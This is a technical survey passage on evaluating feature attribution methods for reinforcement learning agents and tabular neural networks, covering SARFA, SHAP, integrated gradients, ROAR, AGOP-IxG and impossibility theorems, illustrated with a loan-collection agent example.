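The network is also more likely to underestimate than overestimate the value of an action that the agent seldom takes. If it overestimates the value of rescheduling, the agent tries rescheduling and corrects the estimate, but if it underestimates the value, the agent avoids rescheduling and the error can persist.

Action values have a further problem, which affects common actions too. Suppose the agent prefers to send a reminder and someone asks why it didn't reschedule. The slopes below are for a change of one standard deviation in each feature:

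| Feature | State value | Advantage of rescheduling | Action value of rescheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +5.0 | +0.2 | +5.2 |
| Unanswered reminders | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

Income changes the action value by 5.2, but 5.0 of that is the same for every action, because richer borrowers pay back more whatever the lender does. Only the remaining 0.2 affects which action the agent chooses. Unanswered reminders affect that choice more than seven times as much as income does, yet they rank second to income in the attributions of the action value.

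Lerma and Lucas added the same function to each of their logits. The action values in a Q-network already share a function by design, which is the state value. Subtracting one action value from another cancels the state value, just as subtracting one logit from another cancels the added function.

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest value, the state value equals that action's value, so the advantage of the chosen action is always zero. Unless two actions tie, the plain gradient of the chosen action's value is therefore the gradient of the state value. It shows what makes the borrower's situation promising, but it does not show why the agent preferred a reminder.

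### Tests on board games and images

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap two black pieces. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it from the board lowers the value of every move, so methods that measure the change in value mark the queen as important.

Their method, SARFA, removes or blurs one feature at a time, and so needs no gradients. It applies a softmax to the action values, which cancels any change that all actions share, and records the drop $\Delta p$ in the share of the chosen action. It then measures how much the feature disturbs the balance among the other actions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, and combines the two results:

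$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

Puri and colleagues showed 40 chess players 15 puzzles, with or without a map of the important pieces:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 s |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 s |
| Change across all moves or in the state value | 41% | 71 s |
| Change in the chosen move's value | 25% | 102 s |

Maps of the chosen move's value did worse than no map, which fits the example of the queen. However, the study measures how useful the maps are to people. A map of the engine's move also hints at the solution, so a good result doesn't prove that the map reflects the engine's calculation.

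SARFA works poorly for improbable actions. If an action's share is 0.01, removing a feature can't lower it by more than 0.01, so the score can't exceed 0.02. A feature that lowers the action's share has a negative $\Delta p$, which is outside the range from 0 to 1 that Puri and colleagues define for their scores. But someone who asks why the agent didn't take the action wants to know about that feature. The softmax also depends on the unit of reward. Action values of 10 and 9 give shares of 0.73 and 0.27, but if the lender counts in tens of euros instead of hundreds, the values become 100 and 90 and the second share drops to 0.00005, even though the agent's choice stays the same.

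Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested SARFA and four other perturbation methods on DQN agents that play four Atari games from screen images. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also started from a fully disturbed image and restored the highest-scoring pixels, measuring the effect on the state value and on the choice of action separately.

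One popular method sums the squared changes in all the action values. Its maps depended little on the weights of the output layer, but focusing the method on a specific action fixed this. The weights may have mattered so little because a change in state value enters the sum once for every action. Huber and colleagues conclude that analysing the choice of action requires different methods from analysing the state value.

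### Reconstructing the agent's moves

Chen and colleagues asked whether an agent's action can be recovered from the attributions. For each feature near the agent, such as a dot of food in Pac-Man, they find the action for which the feature has the highest attribution and count one vote for that action. The agreement score is the share of states in which the action with the most votes matches the agent's actual move.

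In one version of the game, the state resembles tabular data because it is a set of grids that mark with 0 or 1 whether each cell contains food, a ghost or another element. Over 7,419 states, the food votes matched the agent's move in 66 to 68 per cent of cases when the attributions came from occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and records the change. With plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, they matched in 27 to 30 per cent of cases, while a random guess among four moves would be right about a quarter of the time. In the games with image input, no method exceeded 46 per cent, and the gradient methods sometimes matched or beat occlusion.

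Chen and colleagues suggest that gradient methods average over states that can't occur, and note that an all-zero baseline has no clear meaning in a game. The 0/1 grids have the same problem as the self-employment code, since no board contains half a dot of food. Occlusion removes the whole dot and leaves a board that could occur.

They also report better agreement when the attributions explain the softmax of the action values instead of the raw values. This may not mean that the attributions are better. In the earlier example with classes A, B and C, the feature would vote for C if the slopes came from the logits, but for A, the most probable class, if they came from the probabilities. The probability factor shifts every vote towards actions that already have a high softmax probability, which raises agreement with the agent's choice. It also means that a feature will almost never vote for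 an improbable action, even one it strongly supports.

### Agents with tabular states

*Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management* (Małota, Koperek and Funika, 2023) applies integrated gradients to agents that rent virtual machines. Most of the agents take seven numbers as input, including processor load, memory use and the time jobs spend waiting. The agents can do nothing, or add or remove a small, medium or large machine. Each machine costs 0.20 dollars an hour, and delays carry a penalty.

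In one case, a DQN agent removed a large machine although processor load was high, jobs were waiting and few machines were running. The attributions pointed mainly to processor load. Małota and colleagues judged the decision a mistake, and the tool helped them find something odd. But it explained only the action with the highest value, so its scores largely describe how good the situation looked. An engineer would probably ask why the agent didn't add a machine, and answering that requires the difference between the values of the two actions. Małota and colleagues also don't name a baseline, so a reader can't tell what the load was compared with.

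Małota and colleagues also trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, and explained the action that the agent had sampled. Such an agent sometimes samples an action to which it gave a probability of only 2 per cent. If the tool explains that probability, its scores are tiny for the decisions that look most surprising.

To check their attributions, they retrained a PPO agent without the recent waiting time, a feature with a negligible average score. The new agent performed comparably, and the other features' scores barely changed. However, it still had access to the overall waiting time, and retraining tests whether the task requires a feature, not whether the original agent used it.

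The difference between those two tests was large in a 2024 experiment by Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents steer a lunar lander and five simulated robots, using 8 to 27 numeric features. They computed SHAP values for the actions and averaged the absolute values to rank the features. They then fixed one feature at its average and let the trained agent run for 100 episodes. If the ranking is right, fixing an important feature should cost the agent a lot of reward, which gives a correlation near −1:

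| Task | Correlation between importance and remaining reward |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | −0.83 |
| Walker | −0.69 |
| Ant | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | −0.53 |
| Hopper | −0.04 |

For the one-legged hopper, holding any feature constant ruined the agent's performance, whatever the feature's SHAP score. But when Engelhardt and colleagues trained new hoppers with one feature removed, most reached a reward of around 3,000, compared with 3,660 for the full agent. A retraining check would therefore have made most of those features look nearly dispensable, although the original agent depended on them.

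Several features with low scores were vital in other tasks too. When Engelhardt and colleagues watched the failures, they saw robots falling over or leaving the permitted range of positions. They suspect that SHAP handles interactions between features badly and that unstable robots make this worse. Averaging could also contribute, because it hides a feature that matters only in the instant before a fall. The experiment can't test rarely selected actions, because the agents choose continuous amounts of force instead of picking from a list.

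Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, come closer to a test of rare actions. They compared seven explanation methods on four games with tabular states. In one of them, Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. The benchmark sets the features with the highest scores to zero and measures how often the agent still takes the same action, averaged over different numbers of features. It then does the same for the features with the lowest scores. A good explanation gives a low first number and a high second one:

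| Method | Lunar lander | Cart pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.84 | 0.61 / 0.51 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.19 / 0.66 | 0.38 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.47 |
| SARFA | 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
| TabularSHAP | 0.12 / 0.69 | 0.13 / 0.96 | 0.33 / 0.57 |

For six of the seven methods, removing the features rated important disturbed the Flappy Bird agent less than removing those rated unimportant. Xiong and colleagues link this difficulty to the imbalance in how often the agent selects each action. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, however, did well in the other two games.

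The imbalance may not be the cause. SARFA also had the wrong order in games without that imbalance. Setting features to zero can itself favour one action. An agent that always did nothing after the replacement would match its original choice in 91 per cent of states, while one that always flapped would match it in 9 per cent. In a test that added slight noise instead of setting features to zero, integrated gradients had the best result of the seven methods for the important features in Flappy Bird. Xiong and colleagues don't report separate results for flapping and doing nothing, so the explanations of flaps could be better or worse than the rest.

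### Surrogate models of a policy

TabularSHAP, the method that did best when the benchmark set features to zero, explains a surrogate model instead of the agent's network. Xiong and colleagues record which action the agent takes in each state, train boosted trees to predict it, and compute SHAP values for the trees. The trees can leave out the state value, because the recorded actions contain only the agent's choice. They also avoid the arbitrary slopes between 0 and 1. In a basketball game with 520 features, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per explanation, compared with about ten seconds for a gradient-based version of SHAP.

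The record doesn't show how close the decision was. If the lender's agent always takes the best action, a borrower for whom rescheduling was a close second looks the same in the record as one for whom it was the worst option. An action the agent never takes doesn't appear in the data, so the surrogate can't explain why the agent avoids it.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, train decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression as surrogates. They explain agents in two Atari games, where a network first compresses the images to 16 features, and in a lunar lander with eight physical measurements. In the lander, vertical speed had the highest SHAP importance for all three training methods, which makes sense because the lander has to slow its descent.

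In the Atari results, two agents trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), another policy-gradient method, took the same action in every recorded state, more than 170,000 states in one game and 278,000 in the other. All their SHAP values were negligible, which is correct for an output that never changes. An action that the agent never takes would also get scores of zero, because "taken or not" is constant for that action. The network's logits could still depend strongly on the features, since an agent that always takes the most probable action behaves the same whether that action's probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

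But those agents always took the action in question. None of these four studies of tabular states compares scores for common and rarely chosen actions of the same agent. The claim that a softmax policy's improbable actions are both weakly trained and weakly explained therefore still rests on a derivation, and the size of the effect in trained agents is unknown.

Qian and colleagues' surrogates also show that a good average match can hide errors on rare actions. In a simplified tree for one Ms. Pac-Man agent, one branch covers 76,141 states and always predicts action 7. The branch is right 99.7 per cent of the time but wrong in all 242 states where the agent took another action. Likewise, a surrogate that never predicts rescheduling would agree with the lender's agent in 99 per cent of cases.

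How much such errors matter depends on the states in which they occur. For the lunar lander's DQN agent, the tree agreed with the agent in 78 per cent of states and logistic regression in 73 per cent. When the surrogates flew the lander, the tree earned 46 per cent of the agent's reward and logistic regression 198 per cent. Logistic regression earned too much to be a faithful copy of the agent, so a high reward doesn't prove that a surrogate explains the agent well either. The lender should check how often the surrogate reproduces each action, especially the one the lender wants to explain.

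Linear regression failed badly because it predicts the number of the action. In the lunar lander, 0 means doing nothing, 1 firing the left engine and 2 firing the main engine. If actions 0 and 2 are equally common in similar states, the regression predicts 1, which fires the left engine. Coding occupations as 1 to 4 creates the same false order, which also affects attributions. Qian and colleagues' formula for agents without random choices averages the action itself, so its scores have a clear meaning only if the action's numerical value has one.

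### Why this action, and why not that one?

The lender can avoid most of these problems by deciding on the comparison before it computes any scores.

| Question about the borrower | Policy-based agent | Value-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| How promising is this case? | A separate estimate of the state value, if the agent has one | Highest action value |
| Why a reminder? | Log-odds of the reminder | Reminder minus the next-best action |
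| Why not reschedule? | Logit for rescheduling minus logit for the reminder | Value of rescheduling minus value of the reminder |

The question about the reminder usually involves actions the agent has tried often, but the question about rescheduling depends on an action it may have rarely tried. If the errors are independent, the earlier standard errors of 2.4 and 0.3 give the difference between the two action values a standard error of about 2.4. A difference of −1 could therefore easily be due to chance with only 17 tries. The lender should print the number of tries in similar states next to the scores.

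Xiong and colleagues describe a case where this kind of question led to a bug fix. In the fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint*, computer-controlled agents attacked twice before using a special skill, although experts use it after one attack. TabularSHAP showed that, at the decisive step, the feature that counted most against the skill was one that marked it as unavailable. The engineers found that, after an attack, the game's interface failed to register that the player was still on the ground. Once they had fixed this bug, the agents learned the experts' sequence. The successful fix is better evidence for the explanation than a plausible ranking of features would be, although a yes/no feature that blocks an action is probably among the easiest causes to find.

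If the agent runs in a simulator, the lender can also test the neglected action. The lender runs 100 simulations from the borrower's state, forcing the agent to reschedule first and then letting it continue as usual. It then runs 100 more with a reminder as the first action. If rescheduling earns more on average, the agent avoids it by mistake. An explanation of the agent's scores can then show which features contributed to that mistake, but the lender can't use it to tell the borrower why rescheduling would have been a bad idea.

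## Testing attributions on tabular networks

The lender's records show who defaulted but not how much age contributed to anyone's risk, so researchers can't check an attribution against a known answer. They use three kinds of test instead.

| Test | Procedure | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known effects | Generate data from a formula, train a network, and compare its attributions with the formula | The scores match the formula | Whether the network learned the formula |
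| Removal and retraining | Delete the top-ranked features, train again, and measure the loss of accuracy | The features carried information about the outcome | Whether the original network used them |
| Changed inputs | Predict from the scores how the output will respond to a change, then run the network | The scores describe this network's response | Whether they answer any other question |

Some of these tests compare attributions with the features that are responsible for the outcome in the data, and others with the features that influence the model's prediction, a distinction made by Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. Suppose default depends only on income, but the network has also learned to use postcodes. An attribution that gives the postcode a large score is then wrong about default, but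 it can still be faithful, because faithfulness concerns what the network uses.

Tests with synthetic data often judge attributions against the formula that generated the data. *XAI-Units* points out that a trained network may not match that formula, and argues for models whose weights the researcher sets by hand. The lender's three-feature network is an example, because its weights are known exactly. But a hand-built network doesn't reproduce the quirks of training, such as arbitrary slopes between the codes 0 and 1.

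### AGOP-IxG: a filter for gradients

In May 2026, Katakam used synthetic tables to compare a new method, AGOP-IxG, with four established ones. The name combines "average gradient outer product" with "input times gradient". The method has five steps:

1. For every training row, compute the gradient $g$ of the predicted class's logit.
2. Multiply the entries of $g$ in pairs and average the products over all rows. This gives a matrix, $M = \frac{1}{n}\sum g\,g^\top$, which records how strongly the output responds to each feature and which features' slopes vary together.
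3. Split $M$ into its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in the space of gradients. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how strong the gradients are in that direction. Drop every direction whose eigenvalue is 1 per cent of the largest or less, and call the rest $M_K$.
4. For the row to be explained, multiply its gradient by $M_K$, then by each feature's distance from the training average: $e_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,(M_K\,g)_i$.
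5. Take absolute values and scale them to sum to 1.

The filter should keep patterns that recur across the training data and remove slopes peculiar to a few rows. As an example, suppose three standardised features have slopes of size 3, 1 and 0.2 in every row, with signs that vary independently. The diagonal entries of $M$ are then 9, 1 and 0.04, and the others are zero. The direction with 0.04 falls below the threshold. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on all three features, the shares are:

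| Feature | Size of slope | Gradient times input | AGOP-IxG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 71% | 96% |
| Age | 1 | 24% | 4% |
| Shoe size | 0.2 | 5% | 0% |

The ranking stays the same, but the filter has in effect cubed the slopes it kept, so age looks far less important than it is. The scores also have no sign and no longer add up to a change in the output.

The filter also makes scores depend on the units of each feature, a problem that gradient times input avoids. In the example, measuring income in euros instead of thousands of euros would divide both its entry in $M$ and its unscaled score by a million. Katakam avoids this by standardising every feature.

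The filter can remove a pattern that matters in only a few rows. Suppose the network predicts default for 0.5 per cent of borrowers, and their gradients are as long as everyone else's but involve different features. The eigenvalue for their direction is then about 0.5 per cent of the largest, so the filter removes that direction, and every feature scores zero for these borrowers.

### Results on three synthetic tables

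Katakam generated tables with 5,000 rows, 20 numeric features and three classes. Each class had a score computed from a few features, and the label was the class with the highest score after the addition of random noise. There were three versions of the task:

- In the linear task, each class score was a weighted sum of the same five features.
- In the sparse nonlinear task, the scores were $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$, $x_2 x_3 + x_4$ and $\cos(x_0 + x_1) + x_3^2$.
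- In the interaction task, they were $x_0 x_1 + x_2$, $x_3 x_4 + x_5$ and $x_0 x_3 + x_1 x_4$.

For each task, Katakam repeated the procedure with four random seeds, generating new data and training a new ReLU network each time. The table gives the average rank correlation between the computed and true scores, followed by the share of attribution that went to features with a true score of zero. A good method has a high correlation and a low share.

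| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 / 7% | 0.52 / 24% | 0.53 / 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 / 16% | 0.51 / 41% | 0.47 / 50% |
| LIME | 0.70 / 17% | 0.36 / 62% | 0.23 / 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 25% | 0.40 / 45% | 0.43 / 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 / 30% | 0.40 / 46% | 0.43 / 54% |

AGOP-IxG had the best result in every column, although its rank correlation was only slightly higher than LIME's on the linear task and SHAP's on the sparse one. It took at most 0.1 seconds for the 1,000 test rows, while SHAP took about 33 seconds.

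The correlations understate how well the methods rank the features. On the linear task, 15 of the 20 features have a true score of exactly zero, so they tie for last place. A method that gives those 15 slightly different scores can't reach a rank correlation above 0.76, even if it orders the other five perfectly. AGOP-IxG's 0.71 is therefore close to that maximum.

### What the benchmark counts as true

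Katakam designed the method, the tasks and the measures, so a replication by someone else would be stronger evidence. But the definition of the true scores matters more than who runs the tests.

For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam computed the slope of the true class score by finite differences and multiplied it by the feature's value. The true scores are therefore gradient times input, applied to the formula instead of the network. Integrated gradients and SHAP define a contribution differently and would lose points even on a perfect network. Take the class score $x_2 x_3 + x_4$ with values of 1.2, 1.2 and 1, and a baseline of zero, which is the average of these features:

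| Feature | "True" score (slope times value) | Integrated gradients of the same formula |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| $x_3$ | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| $x_4$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Integrated gradients rank $x_4$ first, while the benchmark ranks it last. The benchmark's "true" scores are slope times value, which counts the product twice, once for each factor, so they add up to 3.88 although the class score is 2.44. This definition can't explain why AGOP-IxG beat ordinary gradient times input, which uses the same definition, so that comparison is the better evidence that the filter helps.

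Some of the true scores also describe effects that no network could learn from the labels. If a feature had the same weight in all three class scores, it would never affect which class won, as with any function shared by all logits. The benchmark would still give it a large true score, even though training on the labels would not teach a network to use it.

The share of attribution given to irrelevant features has other weaknesses as a measure. Katakam reports that the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on training data for the sparse and interaction tasks, although some labels resulted from noise. A network can only do that by memorising the noise, perhaps using the irrelevant features. A method that filters out those features may therefore get a better score by hiding what the network does. A method can also lower this share by cubing its scores, which doesn't change how it ranks the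 features.

Finally, Katakam excluded every test row that the network misclassified, between 8 and 16 per cent of the rows, because a network may reach a wrong answer through features that don't appear in the formula. That reason is sound, but a network may also use such features when it is right, so the exclusion doesn't remove the mismatch between formula and network. It also discards the predictions that a lender has most reason to investigate. The networks' average confidence in these wrong predictions was still about 0.94.

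### Removing features and retraining

Real data comes with no formula to compare attributions with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the features of every input by attribution, replace the top-ranked fraction with an average value in both the training and test data, and train a new network from scratch. If accuracy falls steeply, the ranking has found informative features. A random ranking serves as the control.

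Without retraining, a network may fail on altered inputs simply because they are unlike its training data. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent without retraining, but only to 63.5 per cent with it. The tests of Reveal-IG replaced features without retraining, so unfamiliar inputs could have caused some of the changes they measured.

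Hooker and colleagues also tested an artificial table with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put the informative ones last. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy soon began to fall, as it would with a good ranking, but with retraining it stayed level until they had removed 75 per cent of the features and started on the informative ones. On photographs, the plain gradient and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, while a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did much better.

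However, the attributions came from the original network, not the new one. If a table contains both income and tax paid, the original network may rely on income alone. When income is removed, the new network can use tax instead, with almost the same accuracy. The robot hopper is an extreme case because it failed when any feature was fixed but could be retrained without most of them.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a ranking can score better on ROAR after losing all information about the model. The paper's example, adapted here to the lender, has two yes/no columns: high income, which determines repayment perfectly, and the result of a coin toss. One network relies on income and another, badly trained, relies on the coin. A truthful attribution for the second network ranks the coin first. ROAR removes the coin, but the retrained network predicts perfectly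 from income, so the attribution gets a poor score. A rule that always ranks income first would get the best possible score without using any information about either network.

The experiments on photographs showed a bias towards blurry attributions. Blurring the scores, which adds no information about the network, improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The coin example carries over to a table whose columns are in arbitrary order, but this bias shouldn't, because it depends on neighbouring pixels.

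### A near-tie on two real tables

Katakam ran ROAR on two public datasets. Adult Income has 45,222 people and 104 columns, and the label is whether a person's income is high. Credit Card Default has 30,000 customers and 23 features. For each method, Katakam averaged the scores over all training rows, replaced between 5 and 50 per cent of the columns with their averages, and retrained. The whole test took 200 training runs.

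The result is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share removed, where lower is better:

| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.394 | 0.381 |
| Gradient times input | 0.394 | 0.383 |
| LIME | 0.395 | 0.374 |
| SHAP | 0.397 | 0.376 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.401 | 0.379 |

Dividing these areas by 0.5, the width of the range, gives average accuracies. On Adult Income, accuracy averaged 79 to 80 per cent during the removals, compared with 81.5 per cent before. On Credit Card Default, it averaged 75 to 77 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent before. AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset and third on the other, but Katakam regards the differences as too small to matter and concludes that all five methods found comparably important features.

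The near-tie may reflect the test more than the methods. Katakam included no random ranking, so the results can't show whether any of the methods beat chance. Many of the 104 columns in Adult Income come from one-hot encoding. After removing a single occupation column, one can often still work out the occupation from the remaining ones. A fairer test would remove all the columns for a categorical feature together. Removing the top-ranked 5 to 10 per cent of columns even raised accuracy slightly, which Katakam attributes to correlated features.

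Accuracy is also a poor measure when one class dominates. In the credit data, about 78 per cent of customers did not default, so a model that always predicted "no default" would be right slightly more often than Katakam's network. A retrained network could stop detecting defaults entirely and still be as accurate as before.

ROAR on averaged scores also doesn't test what Ana needs. Katakam notes that it measures a ranking for the whole dataset, while AGOP-IxG is meant to explain individual predictions.

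### A theorem about changed inputs

The lender can use Ana's attributions to predict whether a higher income would help her, then check the prediction by running the network with the higher income. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on such predictions.

Someone wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the output as one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. The output might rise with age, for instance, or fall. The person sees only the attributions. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models under consideration. The theorem has three conditions:

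- The attribution method satisfies completeness and is linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The feature can take any value in an interval that extends beyond $\delta$ on both sides, and some of the baselines lie in that interval but further than $\delta$ from the present value.
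- The models under consideration include every function that shows one of the two behaviours within $\delta$ and continues as a piecewise linear function outside. Moderately large ReLU networks can represent such functions when the two behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

Then every rule for deciding from the attributions satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

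The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same attribution. For a 40-year-old applicant, a baseline age of 25 and a $\delta$ of two years, they could look like this, with straight lines between the points:

| Age | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 38 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 42 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| Attribution of age at 40 | +0.75 | +0.75 |

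Completeness requires the attribution to be 2.00 − 1.25 = 0.75 in both models, although one more year of age raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The plain gradient is +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B, so it distinguishes the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, it can also fail, as it did for the 27-year-old whose result depended on a threshold at 25.

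The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that integrated gradients are wrong half the time. It allows any function in a rich class of models, whereas training on real data may produce only simple ones. In a linear model, the third condition fails and the attributions determine the response exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyze an average case, using a family of simple polynomials with one random coefficient, and show that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope in at least a quarter of the models.

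The proof covers features with continuous values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but not to yes/no columns such as self-employment. If the baseline differs from Ana only in occupation, then by completeness, the attribution for occupation equals how much switching her occupation changes the model's output, which she might ask about.

### Experiments on five tables and three image datasets

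Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions in trained networks using five tabular datasets, on the origin of wines, credit approval, chess positions, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. They also used three image datasets, containing handwritten digits, clothes and small photographs. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs.

They changed one numeric feature at a time, by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. The attributions then had to answer two questions:

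- Would raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- Does the output vary more with this feature than it does for 80 per cent of the cases in a comparison sample?

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on only some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

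Some of the poor results for SHAP and integrated gradients follow from how the test used the scores. For the question about direction, the test took a larger positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. But Ana's age has an attribution of +0.25 relative to the average applicant, although growing older would lower her default logit. In a linear model, this interpretation is right only for people whose value is above the average, so it can be little better than chance even when the attribution is exact. Dividing Ana's attribution by her distance from the baseline, 0.25/(−5), gives the correct slope of −0.05.

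This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No one's value is below the minimum, so the sign of the attribution matches the average slope between the baseline and the input. The average baseline did well in Koenen and Wright's simulations because those measured how much a feature had contributed, not what would happen if it changed. Still, both baselines often performed close to guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, so this arithmetic doesn't explain every failure. The theorem still holds because it covers every way of using the scores, including division.

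If someone asks about a single feature, the lender can answer more directly by running the network at several ages near Ana's and reporting the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs can detect whether a feature matters with any desired reliability, if the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs gave perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90 per cent. For one feature in a small tabular network, 20 runs take a fraction of a second.

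### Easier on tables than on images

Bilodeau and colleagues found that the tasks were generally easier on tables than on images, which runs against the idea that tabular data are especially hard for attribution methods. Many results for tables were far from random guessing, while those for images clustered around it. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on tables can be quite simple functions, so the slope at one point is a good guide to how the function behaves nearby.

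The conjecture fits the finding that plain networks smooth over fine detail in tabular labels, so the function a network learns may be smooth even when the labels are irregular. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) provides indirect support. On two tabular datasets, one about criminal defendants and one about loan applicants, explanation methods disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on logistic regression, which is linear. They also disagreed more on the dataset with 20 features than on the one with seven. On photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

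Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, though. In Krishna and colleagues' tables, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Four correct methods would be expected to produce this pattern if the first pair measures rates and the second measures contributions.

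Bilodeau and colleagues didn't test their conjecture by comparing simple and complex networks on the same table. The questions in the image tasks were also about single pixels, and changing one pixel by 10 per cent of its range hardly affects most photographs. Questions about whole regions might have been easier. The comparison therefore shows that questions about one feature in these tables were easier than questions about one pixel, but not which difference between the settings was responsible.

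### What a fair ground truth requires

In work dated September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues try to fix the mismatch between formula and network. For each row, they derive the true scores from the trained network by changing one feature and recording the change in output. The changed row must be one that could occur in the training data, or the result may reflect the network's behaviour on impossible inputs.

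Their table has three features that take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

The true score of a feature is the network's output minus its output with that feature one step lower. Because the training data come from the same grid, the changed row is an ordinary one. To compare the true scores with an attribution, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure their overlap, which is 1 if the two distributions of importance are identical:

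| Method | Overlap on the table | Overlap on black-and-white images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.29 |

The plain gradient's near-perfect result is almost guaranteed, because a step of 0.01 is so small that the output changes by about 0.01 times the derivative, and scaling removes the 0.01. Integrated gradients instead measure how the output changes as the inputs move from zero to their actual values. When $x_1$ is 1, for example, the sine curve is flat, so a small step down barely changes the formula's output. But the first term is at its maximum of 0.5, and integrated gradients of the sum attribute all of that to $x_1$.

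The scores were again higher on the table than on the images, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that this is because the table was less complex. It had three features, while each image had 65,536 pixels. The true scores for images also came from removing whole parts of a drawn bird, such as its wings, which is a much larger change than one step on a grid.

A fair ground truth therefore has to match the question as well as the network. If Ana wants to know what another 500 euros a month would do, the test should change the input by 500 euros. For occupation, it should switch from one real occupation to another. If she asks how she differs from the average applicant, the test needs a baseline. When features interact, it also needs a rule, which no experiment can supply, for dividing their joint effect.

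The choice of truth has a visible effect on which methods win:

| Test | What counts as true | Methods that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Koenen and Wright | The feature's own term in the formula behind the data | Expected gradients, DeepSHAP |
| Katakam, nonlinear tasks | Slope times value in the formula | AGOP-IxG |
| Bilodeau and colleagues | The network's response to changes of up to 10 per cent of the range | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, on some tables |
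| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | The network's response to one small step | Plain gradient |

### Tables, functions or representations?

None of these tests shows that attribution fails because the data are tabular. Results changed a great deal when researchers kept the table the same and changed only the function. Katakam's three tasks all had 20 standardised numeric features, the same number of rows and the same network design. LIME's rank correlation was 0.70 when the class scores were linear and 0.23 when they contained products. Ties among the irrelevant features lower the highest possible correlation on the nonlinear tasks, but by far too little to explain this drop.

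The representation can also cause failures by itself, since changing a feature's unit or zero point can change the attribution scores without changing any prediction. The best-supported explanation is therefore that particular functions and representations cause the failures. Some of these functions and representations are more likely with tables, which mix units and often contain categories and thresholds. But tables have an advantage over images, since they usually have fewer features and each one has a meaning that people can ask about.

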